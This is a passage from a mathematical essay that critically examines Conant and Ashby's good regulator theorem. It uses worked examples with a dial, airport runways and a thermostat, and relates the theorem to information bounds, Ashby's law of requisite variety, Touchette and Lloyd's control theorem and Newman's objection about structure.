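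So the existence of an optimal mapping is a general fact about choosing policies when the state is visible and the regulator's policy doesn't affect how often each state occurs. It doesn't depend on anything special to regulation. Conant and Ashby claimed a practical benefit, that the search for an optimal regulator can be limited to mappings. That benefit remains, but it too would follow from the general fact.

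Moss calls the main theorem "correct but trivial", using an even simpler argument. It gives each state its own set of good actions and has an optimal regulator pick one from each set, which leaves almost nothing to prove. But minimizing entropy doesn't fit this description, because the choices in different states depend on one another. On the dial, a turn from position 3 is good only if it leads to the same final position as the turns from 0, 1 and 2. Moss's argument therefore covers an easier problem than the one Conant and Ashby set, which the argument from corners does cover.

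Turner also complained that low entropy isn't the same as a good result. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one reader replied that Conant and Ashby explicitly defined success as minimal entropy and used "good" to mean keeping the output regular. Wentworth suggested that a problem about utility could be turned into one about entropy by choosing a suitable variable. For instance, if worse outcomes came with more coin tosses, a regulator that minimized the total entropy would avoid them. Another commenter found that the number of tosses would also have to depend on each outcome's probability, which the regulator itself influences. Wentworth conceded that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't work for this construction. The tosses add randomness after the state and action have determined everything else, and the proof allows none at that stage.

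### What the lemma adds

The argument from corners shows that some optimal policy is a mapping. Conant and Ashby's lemma goes further and states that every optimal policy produces a single outcome in each state.

A regulator can maximize expected utility even if the state doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose that final positions 0 and 1 on the dial are each worth 1, and that positions 2 and 3 are worth nothing. A regulator that tosses a coin in every state to choose between 0 and 1 has an expected utility of 1, the maximum. The entropy of the outcome is 1 bit, so a regulator that minimized entropy would never behave this way.

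The difference arises because expected utility is constant along the edge between two equally good corners, so every blend of them is equally good. Blending two corners with equally low entropy, however, always raises entropy if they produce different distributions of outcomes. In the dial example, infinitely many random policies maximize expected utility, but only four policies in total minimize entropy.

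A regulator that minimizes entropy must produce a single outcome in each state. This adds something to the existence of a deterministic optimum, but not much. If no two outcomes have the same utility, an expected-utility maximizer must also produce a single outcome in each state, the best one available there.

The lemma also does not distinguish good regulators from bad ones. All 256 mappings on the dial, including the 24 with the highest possible entropy, produce one outcome per state. Every optimal regulator has this property, but so does any regulator that applies a fixed rule to the state.

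Moss overlooks ties when claiming that the result holds for all optimal regulators. If two disturbances put the system in the same state, and two actions tie in that state, a regulator that can see the disturbance may respond to each disturbance with a different action without doing any worse. No mapping from states to actions describes such a regulator. In the dial example, no two turns tie, so the lemma alone shows that every optimal regulator is a mapping.

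### How the objection developed

Conant and Ashby themselves raised the worry about convenient definitions in 1970. The criticism that later writers cite begins with *The Internal Model Principle*, a post by the mathematical physicist John Baez on the blog Azimuth on 27 January 2016. In a passage that Turner's comment quotes, Baez reported getting "stuck" trying to understand the theorem, because the 1970 paper used basic notation in nonstandard ways and didn't clearly state its hypotheses or its conclusion. He therefore offered a guess at the theorem's core.

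Baez's version keeps the system and the regulator but drops the outcome. The probabilities of the states are fixed, and the regulator's policy is optimal if it minimizes the joint entropy of the state and the action, which measures how spread out the pairs of states and actions are. A standard identity splits this quantity in two:

H(S, R) = H(S) + H(R|S)

The term H(R|S) is the average uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the state. The regulator can't change H(S), so it can only reduce H(R|S), whose lowest value is 0. It reaches 0 exactly when the state determines the action, so a regulator is optimal in Baez's version if and only if it is state-determined.

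In the dial example, all 256 mappings have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so a regulator that always returns the dial to 0 and one that always turns it by 1 are equally optimal. A regulator that overshoots one time in ten has a joint entropy of 2.47 bits, so it counts as worse than both, although it holds the dial far steadier than the one that always turns it by 1. Being good and being a model both mean only that the regulator does not act by chance, and neither depends on how well it regulates.

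The theorem is completely trivial in Baez's reconstruction, but it would be unfair to say the same of Conant and Ashby's original. The reconstruction is better evidence that their paper is unclear than that it proves little. Conant and Ashby judge a regulator by the entropy of the outcome, and only four of the 256 mappings satisfy that criterion. Their proof also has to show that a regulator can stop acting randomly without making the outcome more variable.

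In a February 2021 post, Wentworth followed the original proof more closely. Wentworth accepted the mathematics under Conant and Ashby's assumptions but criticized their notion of a model, and proposed a different theorem with a more demanding notion. In the comments, Turner noted that the paper had 1,317 citations and suggested that readers had trusted its confident title and assumed someone else had checked the proof. Turner had also found an unanswered StackExchange question from someone who wanted a rigorous proof and shared Baez's doubts.

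A later forum post, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, makes the charge of mathematical triviality most directly. Its author was at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked, and asked a friend and a teacher there about the internal model principle, a related result in control theory. Neither recognized it. When it was explained, the teacher said it was trivial, which was probably why no one knew about it. The author admits that the sample was skewed, and two people's unfamiliarity with the internal model principle is weak evidence about the good regulator theorem.

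The post also gives a mathematical reason, treating the result as a corollary of the minimal map theorem. Under that theorem, the smallest summary of some data that keeps everything relevant to an unknown quantity is the probability distribution of that quantity given the data. A regulator that has to infer the system's state could thus discard everything except the probabilities of the possible states. In Conant and Ashby's proof the regulator already sees the state, so the distribution puts probability 1 on a single state, and acting on the distribution is the same as acting on the state. A commenter under the post, evidently Wentworth since the reply mentions "my own version", fully agreed with this view of the original theorem and partly agreed with it for the repaired one.

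By September 2023, doubt had become the standard view on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place. Its index page for the topic, *Good Regulator Theorems*, introduced Conant and Ashby's result as one that "supposedly proves" the claim in their title. Outside the forum, Virgo and colleagues credited Baez and Wentworth with noticing that Conant and Ashby's paper doesn't quite show what its title claims.

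In 2024 Harwood gave a milder verdict, that the theorem is a neat result about random variables and entropy but has little to do with models. Harwood suggested that a very generous reader might treat a state-determined policy as necessary for modelling, though not sufficient. Even this may concede too much. The regulator that returns the dial to 0 nine times out of ten clearly responds to the starting position, but because it occasionally overshoots, its policy is not state-determined.

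## What "simplest" rules out and what the regulator can see

The regulator that overshoots one time in ten fails to be a model only because its action varies by chance when the system is in a given state. By Conant and Ashby's lemma, an optimal regulator cannot mix actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It can still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, and only the word "simplest" in the theorem rules that out.

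How informative the theorem is depends on what the regulator can sense. In the paper's first diagram, the regulator senses the disturbance, but in the proof it responds to the system's state. The triviality objection is much stronger against the setup in the proof than the one in the diagram.

### "Simplest" means free of chance

In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood compares three policies for a state in which two actions tie: always take the first, always take the second, or toss a coin. The theorem's standard of simplicity rules out only the coin toss, and Harwood leaves open whether this is convincing.

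Conant and Ashby thought that a policy made up entirely of ones and zeros was the simplest "in an obvious sense". With several states the sense is less obvious, because a policy can be free of chance and still vary for no reason. Suppose that three states are equally likely and that two actions tie in every one of them, so nothing the regulator does affects the outcome. Every policy is then optimal. There are 2³ = 8 mappings from states to actions, and all of them pass as simplest:

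| Policy | Number of policies | I(R;S) in bits | Passes as simplest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| same action in all three states | 2 | 0 | yes |
| one action in two states, the other action in the third | 6 | 0.92 | yes |
| fair coin in every state | 1 | 0 | no |

In the middle row, one action occurs a third of the time and the other two thirds of the time. The state determines the action, so the information that the action carries about the state equals the action's own entropy:

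I(R;S) = −(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

If a regulator tosses a coin in every state, the proof lets the designer simplify it by arbitrarily keeping one of the tied actions in each state and dropping the other. Suppose the designer keeps r1 in s1 and r2 in the other two states. The information that the regulator's action carries about the system's state then rises from 0 to 0.92 bits, but the outcome does not improve.

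A stricter standard would require as little variation as possible without making the outcome worse, for example by choosing the optimal policies with the lowest action entropy, H(R). This also rules out randomness, by the same argument that the proof applies to outcomes. If a policy mixes two tied actions in some state, shifting all their probability in that state to whichever action is more common over all the states lowers H(R) without changing the outcome. So a policy with the lowest H(R) takes one action in each state, as the theorem requires, but it also avoids using more actions than it needs.

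Only the two constant regulators meet this standard in the tie example. In the three-state example from the proof, 18 mappings are optimal, and their actions carry between 0 and 1.49 bits of information about the state. The stricter standard selects two of them, always choosing r1 and always choosing r3, whose actions carry no information about the state. In both examples, then, the stricter standard excludes the regulators that record the system's state. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that a regulator "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with its system.

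One could also measure simplicity by length of description. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) treats the system and the regulator as interacting computer programs, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose we apply this measure to policies in a case with a thousand states and two actions that are equally good in every state. "Always take r1" and "toss a coin" are both very short descriptions, but most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ mappings are arbitrary lists of a thousand choices, and take about a thousand bits to write down. The coin toss is therefore simpler by this measure than nearly every regulator that is simplest under the theorem's definition, which makes it look even stranger to prefer mappings for their simplicity.

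Conant and Ashby could fairly answer that they never meant simplicity in general, and that a device that tosses coins needs a source of randomness that other devices don't. But then "simplest" adds only determinism, which the critics had said was all that "model" meant.

### When the word is idle

If the outcome table has no ties, "simplest" excludes nothing, because the lemma alone implies that every optimal regulator is a function of the state, however complicated its workings, as in the dial example.

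Whether ties occur depends largely on how finely we describe the outcomes. If there are more actions than possible outcomes, at least two actions must tie in every state. The hunter can aim at the pheasant in countless ways, but the only outcomes are a hit and a miss, so many aims lead to a hit. If we recorded exactly where the shot passed, most of those ties would disappear. The word "simplest" therefore matters most where success means falling into a broad category, which is also where Conant and Ashby thought entropy most useful.

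Some ties come only from the way one lists the actions. A comment under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes a variant, credited to Vivek, that considers only the "consequential parts" of the regulator and the system. If two actions give the same outcome in every state, one can treat them as a single action. In the tie example this leaves only one action, so the regulator has nothing to vary. In the three-state example from the proof it merges r1 with r3, but r2 still ties with both of them in s2 and s3, so the regulator can still choose at random there. Merging actions therefore leaves fewer cases that need the word "simplest", but some still do.

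### Sensing the disturbance

In the paper's first diagram the disturbance acts along two paths. The system responds to it through a mapping φ and the regulator through a mapping ρ, and the two responses jointly determine the outcome:

S = φ(D), R = ρ(D), Z = ψ(R, S)

The proof drops ρ and uses a policy p(R|S), as if the regulator observed the state directly. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth objects that this is a different problem, and that Conant and Ashby never point out the difference. Conant and Ashby did say that the theorem applies equally well to both arrangements they drew. They didn't explain why, but a short argument shows that they were right about the diagram.

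Consider a regulator that senses D, and work out how often it takes each action in a given state by averaging over the disturbances that lead to that state:

p(r|s) = Σ p(d|s) p(r|d), over all d with φ(d) = s

The outcome depends only on the action and the state S, so this policy produces the same p(Z) as the regulator it came from. A regulator that senses the disturbance D therefore can't achieve a lower entropy than the best policy that uses S. It can achieve the same entropy, because D determines S and so the regulator can follow any policy that uses S. Since the minimum entropy is the same, an optimal regulator produces a single outcome in each state even if it senses only D.

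The change of input matters for the conclusion, R = h(S), because a deterministic regulator that receives only S is automatically a function of S, while one that receives D can easily fail to be.

Suppose that each morning a snowdrift or a broken-down plane closes one of an airport's two runways. There are four equally likely disturbances: snow on the north runway, a breakdown on the north runway, snow on the south runway and a breakdown on the south runway. They lead to only two states, north closed and south closed. The control tower learns of the disturbance and sends all planes to one runway, where they land if it is open and wait if it is closed.

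With two possible instructions for each of four disturbances, there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic towers. Only four of them are functions of the state. One always chooses the open runway, one always chooses the closed runway, one always chooses north, and one always chooses south.

| Disturbances in which planes land | Number of towers | Function of the state? | H(Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 1 | yes | 0 |
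| none | 1 | yes | 0 |
| one or three | 8 | no | 0.81 |
| two, both closing the same runway | 2 | yes | 1 |
| two, closing different runways | 4 | no | 1 |

The two optimal towers are both functions of the state. The 12 towers that aren't all do worse, so we don't need "simplest" to exclude them. Here we learn something from the theorem that we couldn't have learned just from knowing that a tower was deterministic.

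The test still doesn't separate good towers from bad ones. A tower that always sends planes north counts as a model and has an entropy of 1 bit, while eight towers that don't count as models have an entropy of 0.81 bits. But unlike in the dial example, some deterministic regulators fail the test here.

How much the theorem restricts the choice of regulator depends on how often different disturbances lead to the same state. With n disturbances, k states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic regulators, of which mᵏ are functions of the state, or one in every mⁿ⁻ᵏ. For the airport this is one in four. With 20 disturbances, four states and three actions, it is one in about 43 million. If every disturbance leads to a state of its own, n equals k and the condition again excludes nothing.

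### Irrelevant details that look like chance

Suppose now planes can approach the open runway from the left or the right and land equally well. One tower has them approach from the left after a snowdrift and from the right after a breakdown. Every plane lands, and the disturbance completely determines the tower's instruction.

Someone who knows only that the north runway is closed can't predict which approach the tower will choose. Planes come from the left and the right equally often, so the tower's policy gives each approach a probability of 1/2. A tower that chose by tossing a coin would have the same policy. The proof doesn't include D, so it doesn't distinguish between the two towers, and "simplest" excludes both.

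When the regulator sees the disturbance, "simplest" rules out more than it does in the proof, because it also excludes regulators that respond to details of the disturbance that make no difference to the state. Wentworth adopts this rule explicitly, counting a regulator as unnecessarily complex if it acts differently on two inputs that imply the same thing about the state and gains nothing by doing so. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood first uses "unnecessary complexity" to mean needless randomness, as Conant and Ashby did, and later extends it to include this needless variation.

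The extension is reasonable, but it makes the weaker sense of "simplest" harder to defend. If needless variation counts as complexity, it seems arbitrary to rule it out only within a state. Six of the eight mappings in the tie example also vary the action for no benefit, but the weaker sense allows them because the action varies only between states. A consistent rule would exclude them too. R = h(S) would still hold, but the mapping might then reveal very little about S.

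### Acting as if it had worked out the state

Wentworth uses the diagram's arrangement to make the theorem's notion of a model "a little less silly". This version assumes that the regulator receives an input other than S and that this input determines S. Wentworth thinks this is probably what Conant and Ashby intended. It answers part of the complaint about the identity regulator, because copying the input no longer guarantees that a regulator counts as a model. If a tower had a separate instruction for each of the four disturbances and copied its input, its action would not be a function of the runway's state.

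A sensible position lies between the paper's title and the charge that the theorem is trivial. The regulator receives the disturbance as input, but if it is optimal and has no needless variation, its actions depend on the disturbance only through the disturbance's effect on the system. It acts as if it first worked out the system's state from the disturbance, then chose its action from that state alone.

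But acting as if it had worked out the state doesn't require working it out. One tower might keep a list with four entries:

- snow on the north runway: use south
- breakdown on the north runway: use south
- snow on the south runway: use north
- breakdown on the south runway: use north

Another tower might first work out which runway is closed and then choose the other. The two towers give the same instructions in every case, so the theorem can't distinguish them, even though nothing in the list stands for "north runway closed". Wentworth states this limit explicitly, and Harwood describes the results as behavioural, not structural. The results restrict how a regulator's outputs depend on its inputs, but not the internal arrangement that produces those outputs.

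With a million disturbances and two states, the list would take so much storage that a designer would have a good reason to build something that works out the state instead. Conant and Ashby's theorem does not include storage requirements, and their "simplest" concerns only the policy, which is the same for both towers.

The phrase "as if" also allows more than one description of the same regulator. Suppose the description of the airport's state included the number of planes waiting as well as which runway was closed. The good tower's instruction would still be a function of the state, so one could say that the tower acts as if it knew the length of the queue, or as if it knew only which runway was closed. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* favours the more economical description, because a decision-maker needs to keep only what is relevant to the outcomes it cares about.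 The constant regulator is the limiting case, because it acts as if it had worked out the state and then ignored it.

The second assumption, that the input determines the state, is also strong. Wentworth notes that one can always make the outcome a definite function of R and S by counting every chance influence as part of S. But then the regulator usually can't sense all of S. When its input leaves the state uncertain, as with a noisy sensor, the theorem needs a different conclusion, about the probabilities of the states.

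### Whether the theorem covers a thermostat

An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, not the disturbance or what the proof calls the state. Harwood had introduced the theorem with a thermostat that measures the temperature outside, and Richard Kennaway, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that real ones don't work that way. In the discussion of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Kennaway asked for a practical example to which the theorem applies, and argued that it doesn't apply to thermostats or to any of control theory.

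Harwood replied that the set-up is a toy model, useful for the theory of agents rather than for making better thermostats. One could imagine the same choice recurring at each moment, with a regulator that knows the state and can predict the outcome without observing it. Harwood also suggested linking copies of the diagram into a chain, so that the temperature at one moment affects the controller at the next. Kennaway rejected this because a thermostat's feedback runs continuously, and another commenter pointed out that the controller in such a chain still senses the outcome rather than S.

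The commenter's point is more damaging. Suppose a draught has a 50% chance of cooling a room by one degree in each time step. At the start of each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and adds enough heat to make up any shortfall, but the reading doesn't indicate whether a draught is coming. The room therefore ends each step either on target or one degree below it, with equal probability, so the entropy is 1 bit. No rule that uses only the reading can do better. A controller that sensed each draught as it arrived could add an extra degree at once and reduce the entropy to 0.

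In the proof's terms, the state in each step consists of the starting temperature and the draught, and a regulator that measures both can reach 0. By that standard the thermostat isn't optimal, even though no device that measures only the room's temperature could do better. So although dividing time into steps makes the thermostat easier to analyse, the theorem still doesn't apply to it.

Conant and Ashby had considered this kind of regulation, which they called error-controlled, and dismissed it as "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They argued that some variation in the outcome must remain, because the regulator can correct an error only after it occurs. Their example of a regulator that senses the cause instead was the cow. When ice-cold air passes over the animal, a recorder in its brain shows the temperature rising with no initial fall, because nerves in the skin have already sensed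 the cold. The brain centre that responds to a fall in blood temperature acts only as a reserve. The rest of their paper considers regulators that sense the cause, though they added that much of it would still hold for error control.

Conant and Ashby's account of error control isn't quite consistent, because their proof covers regulators that sense the state, while their remarks about inferior performance describe regulators that sense the error. In their second diagram, information about the disturbance reaches the regulator through the system, and they later claimed that the theorem covers this arrangement. It does if the regulator senses the state. But such a regulator needn't leave any variation in the outcome. On the dial, for example, it senses the starting position and holds the final position constant. The variation they thought unavoidable arises when a regulator has to wait for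 the outcome, as the thermostat and the cow's reserve system do.

Error control also needs less information than the alternative, which counts against calling it inferior. Kennaway pointed out that a controller that sensed only the weather would have to allow for the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, and the people and pets in the room. A thermostat doesn't have to allow for any of these as long as the heater is strong enough. The weather-sensing controller fits the theorem, but it would need a detailed model in the ordinary sense, which the thermostats people actually install don't need.

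Virgo and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing both the set-up and the standard of success. In their version, the agent acts at each step, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's internal state changes in response. A thermostat might count as good if it keeps the room between 19 °C and 25 °C. More generally, an agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set of joint states of the agent and environment that lies entirely within the acceptable range and that the pair never leaves once inside. The regulator can then succeed despite small errors, and it may learn about the disturbance only from its effect on the outcome.

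## When good regulation needs information about the system

Conant and Ashby's condition for a model, R = h(S), can hold even if the regulator's action carries no information about the system's state. A short argument proves a more informative theorem, which specifies when a good regulator's action must carry such information, and how much. The argument keeps the set-up of the 1970 proof and adds only a number read from the outcome table.

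### How much the action must reveal

Let k be the largest number of states that lead to the same outcome under any one action. On the dial with four positions, a given turn takes each starting position to a different final position, so k = 1. In the three-state example from the proof, r1 leads to outcome a in both s1 and s2, and no action gives the same outcome in all three states, so k = 2.

Write H(S|R) for the average uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action. The mutual information is the amount by which knowing the action reduces the uncertainty:

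I(R;S) = H(S) − H(S|R)

To find an upper limit on H(S|R), suppose first that an observer knows both the action and the outcome. At most k states are consistent with both. Uncertainty among k states is at most log₂ k bits, reached when they are equally likely, so the observer's remaining uncertainty about the state is at most log₂ k bits.

Now suppose that the observer knows only the action. The observer has lost whatever the outcome contributed, but no variable can contribute more information than its own entropy, so the loss is at most H(Z). Therefore

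H(S|R) ≤ H(Z) + log₂ k

and subtracting both sides from H(S) gives

I(R;S) ≥ H(S) − H(Z) − log₂ k

The system starts with H(S) bits of variation. A fixed action can remove up to log₂ k bits by merging up to k states into each outcome, and H(Z) bits may remain in the outcome. The regulator can remove the rest only by varying its action with the state.

The argument doesn't assume that the regulator is optimal, simple or deterministic. It also holds whatever the regulator senses, as long as the action and the state together determine the outcome.

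### What the bound excludes on the dial

The dial's four starting positions are equally likely, so H(S) = 2 bits. Since log₂ k = 0, the bound becomes I(R;S) ≥ 2 − H(Z). If a regulator holds the dial at a single final position, H(Z) = 0, so it needs all 2 bits of information about the starting position.

For a mapping, the information that the action carries depends on how many different turns the regulator uses, and how often:

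| Turns used for the four starting positions | Number of mappings | I(R;S) in bits | Lowest H(Z) the bound allows | Lowest H(Z) any of them achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same turn every time | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| three the same, one different | 48 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| two pairs | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one pair, the other two different | 144 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| all different | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

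Only the 24 mappings in the last row carry enough information for perfect regulation. The bound excludes the other 232, all of which are models of the dial by Conant and Ashby's definition.

The bound also gives a sensible result for the regulator that overshoots one time in ten. Its outcome entropy is 0.47 bits, so its action must carry at least 1.53 bits about the starting position. It carries exactly that much, about three quarters of the maximum. A constant regulator carries none, although it does count as a model under the 1970 definition.

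### When the regulator must be one-to-one

If k = 1 and the outcome never varies, the bound implies that anyone who knows the action also knows the state, so two states can't share an action. On the dial, no two turns work equally well for the same state, so each state also has only one action. The mapping from states to actions is therefore one-to-one and can be reversed. Where actions do tie, the theorem's requirement that the regulator be the "simplest" ensures that each state has only one action.

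So Conant and Ashby's abstract correctly describes the regulator as "isomorphic" with the system in a case like this, at least if both are bare sets. But this requires that the outcome table keep different states apart under every action and that perfect regulation be possible, and their theorem includes neither condition. The second condition fails if the regulator can turn the dial only by 0 or by 2. The table still has k = 1, but two actions can carry at most 1 bit, so the outcome entropy can't fall below 1 bit. The best regulators then use each turn for two starting positions, so nobody could recover the starting position from the turn.

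### Tables that make information unnecessary

If one action gives the same outcome in every state, then k is the number of states. H(S) is then at most log₂ k, so the right-hand side of the bound is zero or negative, and the bound doesn't require any information about the system. The fixed putter on ground that slopes into the hole is an example.

Suppose the dial also has a reset button that sends it to 0 from any position. The starting positions and their probabilities stay the same, but k rises from 1 to 4, and the information needed for perfect regulation falls from 2 bits to none. A regulator that always presses the button always leaves the dial at 0, without any record of where it started.

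The need for information therefore comes from the outcome table together with the variation in the system's states. Conant and Ashby's proof takes the table as given and places no restriction on it. Because their theorem covers the dial both with and without the reset button, it can't establish that good regulation needs information.

Between these extremes, the term log₂ k subtracts information about details that don't affect the result. At the airport where snow or a breakdown closes one of two runways, there are four equally likely disturbances, so H(D) = 2 bits. The control tower's instruction and the disturbance together determine whether planes land, so the argument works with D in place of S. Under a fixed instruction, the two disturbances that close the same runway have the same result, so k = 2. To land every plane, the tower therefore needs at least 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 bit of information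 about the disturbance. It has to respond to which runway is closed, whatever the cause.

Wentworth's stronger theorem, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also relies on a condition of this kind. It assumes that the regulator may later face any task from a set varied enough that, whenever two observations imply different probabilities for the system's states, some task calls for different responses to them.

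### The law of requisite variety

Ashby published a closely related bound in 1956, fourteen years before the theorem. He used "variety" to mean the number of different possibilities, or the logarithm of that number. He imagined a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each of the regulator's moves, and assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, which means k = 1 in the terms used above.

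The law then follows by counting. Each column contains a given outcome at most once, so a regulator with c moves can produce that outcome for at most c disturbances. If there are r disturbances, there must be at least r/c different outcomes. With 12 disturbances and three moves, for example, the regulator can't reduce the number of different outcomes below four. It would need at least 12 moves to produce the same outcome every time.

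Ashby also worked out a version with entropies and one in which an outcome may appear up to k times in a column. Together they give

H(Z) ≥ H(S) − log₂ k − H(R)

with the disturbance playing the part of S. The information bound implies this, because an action can't carry more information than its own entropy, H(R). In fact one line of Ashby's derivation contains the difference between the action's entropy and its entropy given the disturbance. That difference is the mutual information, so the bound was there in 1956 in all but name.

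Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the size of the regulator's repertoire, but a large repertoire isn't enough. A regulator that chooses among the dial's four turns at random, with equal probability, has the maximum variety, 2 bits. But its turns don't depend on the starting position, so the final position is as random as it could be. The law of requisite variety doesn't explain this failure, but the information bound does, because I(R;S) is 0.

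The law is nontrivial because Ashby restricted the table. Oddly, the 1970 theorem dropped this restriction despite its much stronger title.

### Conant on error and cause

The shared information that Conant had tied to regulation in 1969 was mutual information, which he called by its older name, "transinformation". He described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of disturbances, meaning patterns that make the next disturbance partly predictable. In the room with a draught, the thermostat could do no better than 1 bit of outcome entropy because the draughts came at random. Suppose instead that each step repeats the last one, draught or no draught, nine times out of ten. Past errors now carry information about the next disturbance, so a controller that can heat and cool could compare successive readings, work out whether there had just been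 a draught, and allow for the same again. The room would end 90% of steps on target, 5% a degree too cold and 5% a degree too warm, which lowers the entropy to 0.57 bits.

Conant stressed the channel capacity of regulators that respond to causes, meaning the most information that can pass through the regulator. By the bound, this capacity limits how much the regulator can reduce the outcome entropy. For example, if a sensor on the dial reports only whether the starting position is in the pair 0 and 1 or in the pair 2 and 3, at most 1 bit can reach the action, and the outcome entropy can't be less than 1 bit. A regulator achieves this minimum by leaving the dial alone for the first pair and turning it by 2 for the second.

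### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

The best-known result of this kind came three decades later, in Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). The paper compared closed-loop controllers, which act on information about a system, with open-loop controllers, whose actions don't depend on the system's state. An open-loop controller may always take the same action or choose at random.

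Touchette and Lloyd measured success by how far a controller lowers the entropy of the system between its initial state, S, and its final state, Z. Let B be the largest reduction that any blind controller can achieve, from any initial distribution of states. Their theorem is

H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(R;S)

so each bit of entropy that a controller removes beyond B requires at least one bit of information about the initial state. Unlike the argument from k, the theorem also covers systems in which chance affects the outcome after the controller has acted.

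In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd gave a proof that treats an informed controller as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes some particular action r. The states that occur on those occasions have a distribution of their own, and the controller does the same thing to all of them, just as a blind controller would. Their entropy therefore falls by at most B. Averaging over the actions gives

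H(Z|R) ≥ H(S|R) − B

The outcome's entropy, H(Z), is at least H(Z|R), because knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty. Replacing H(S|R) with H(S) − I(R;S) then gives the theorem.

When the action and the state fully determine the outcome, B is log₂ k. A blind controller does best when the system is equally likely to start in any of k states that share an outcome under some action, and the controller takes that action. The bound derived above is therefore a special case of Touchette and Lloyd's. They also noted that the need for information depends on the available actions. A controller that can only leave a bit alone or flip it needs information to bring the bit to a fixed value, but it would need none if it had an action that sent both values to the same one.

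B can be negative. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow with time. If every available action doubles them at each step, uncertainty about the state grows by one bit per step under a blind controller. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies that a controller has to gather at least one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. To hold the state within an interval of one millimetre, it would have to measure the state to within half a millimetre.

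B is not the best that blind control could do from the same starting point. *Proof Explained*, a forum post that goes through the theorem step by step, warns against this misreading with a guessing game. A computer draws a string of five binary digits, and the regulator names a string. The output is 00000 if the two match, and otherwise a random string other than 00000.

Suppose that the computer draws one of two strings, neither of them 00000, with equal probability. The initial entropy is 1 bit. A blind regulator does best by always naming one of the two, but it is wrong half the time, so the output entropy is about 3.48 bits. A regulator that knows which string the computer drew reduces the entropy to 0, so one bit of information improves the result by about 3.48 bits. The theorem still holds because B is 0 in this game. If the initial string were certain, a blind regulator could name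 it every time and keep the entropy at 0.

Results of this type don't require entropy. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to convex cost functions.

### Inferring information from success

*Proof Explained* presents the inequality as a selection theorem, meaning a result about what must be true of any policy that performs well enough. The environment can lower entropy on its own, so a fall in entropy doesn't by itself show that the regulator uses information. For example, if every initial string leads to 00000 whatever the regulator does, the environment alone reduces the entropy to 0. But the environment and a blind policy together can't produce a fall greater than B, so when the fall is greater, the regulator's action must carry information about the initial state.

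An observer can apply this argument without seeing what the regulator does, using only the entropies before and after, and B. In another version of the guessing game, a wrong guess leaves the computer's string unchanged. Each guess can merge only two strings, the guessed one and 00000, so B is 1 bit. If all 32 strings are equally likely and a regulator lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17 bits, then the regulator must have at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information about the string.

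The regulator in the example sees the first four digits and always guesses that the fifth is 1, so it has 4 bits of information about the string. The inferred lower bound is correct but well below this figure. An observer can raise the bound to 3 bits by testing the same regulator on strings that all end in 1, because the initial entropy is then 4 bits and the regulator guesses correctly every time.

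### Whether this is only correlation

A critic can object that mutual information measures only statistical dependence, which is much less than a model. Relabeling the actions leaves I(R;S) unchanged, even if the regulator's actions no longer match what the situation requires. Of the 24 regulators in the dial example that have the full 2 bits of mutual information, only four hold the dial still. Another four, including the identity regulator, leave 1 bit of outcome entropy, and the other 16 leave 1.5 bits.

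A controller can waste partial information in the same way. Touchette and Lloyd analysed a controller that tries to bring a varying quantity to zero by subtracting a noisy reading of it. If the noise varies as much as the quantity and both follow a bell curve, the reading carries half a bit of information about the quantity, by their formulas. Subtracting the whole reading replaces the original variation with an equal amount of noise, so the entropy doesn't fall. Subtracting half the reading lowers the entropy by half a bit, the most the theorem allows.

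The objection is correct, but it is weaker than the one against the 1970 theorem. The information bound excludes most mappings on the dial if regulation has to be perfect, and fewer as the standard drops, whereas the 1970 definition never excludes any. A bad regulator can satisfy the bound, but every good one must, so it is the kind of necessary condition that Conant and Ashby's defenders wanted from the original theorem.

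This information is about which state occurs. To use it, a regulator must also take actions that suit the outcome table. *Proof Explained* lists as an open problem whether one can prove a similar theorem about policies that model the system's dynamics.

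## What a mapping would need to count as a model

The information bound shows that a good regulator's action must often carry information about the system's state. A critic can accept this and still deny that the regulator is a model, since a smoke alarm carries information about a fire without being a model of it. The critic then needs to explain what else a model requires. The usual answer is that a model must share the system's structure, but this requirement is easy to meet.

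### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic qualities. The mathematician Max Newman's reply, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), kept Russell's definition of structure. Two collections, each with a relation among its members, have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that one collection's relation holds between members exactly when the other's relation holds between their partners. For example, a drawing with a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other has the same structure as the group's acquaintances.

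Newman objected that a collection with enough members can have any structure. For example, we can give four coins the structure of a counter that steps through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. We label the coins A to D in any order and define a relation that holds only from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. The coins now have the same structure as the counter, although they don't count anything. Five other relations on the same coins would also match the counter. So if we are told that some relation among the coins matches the counter, we learn only how many coins there are.

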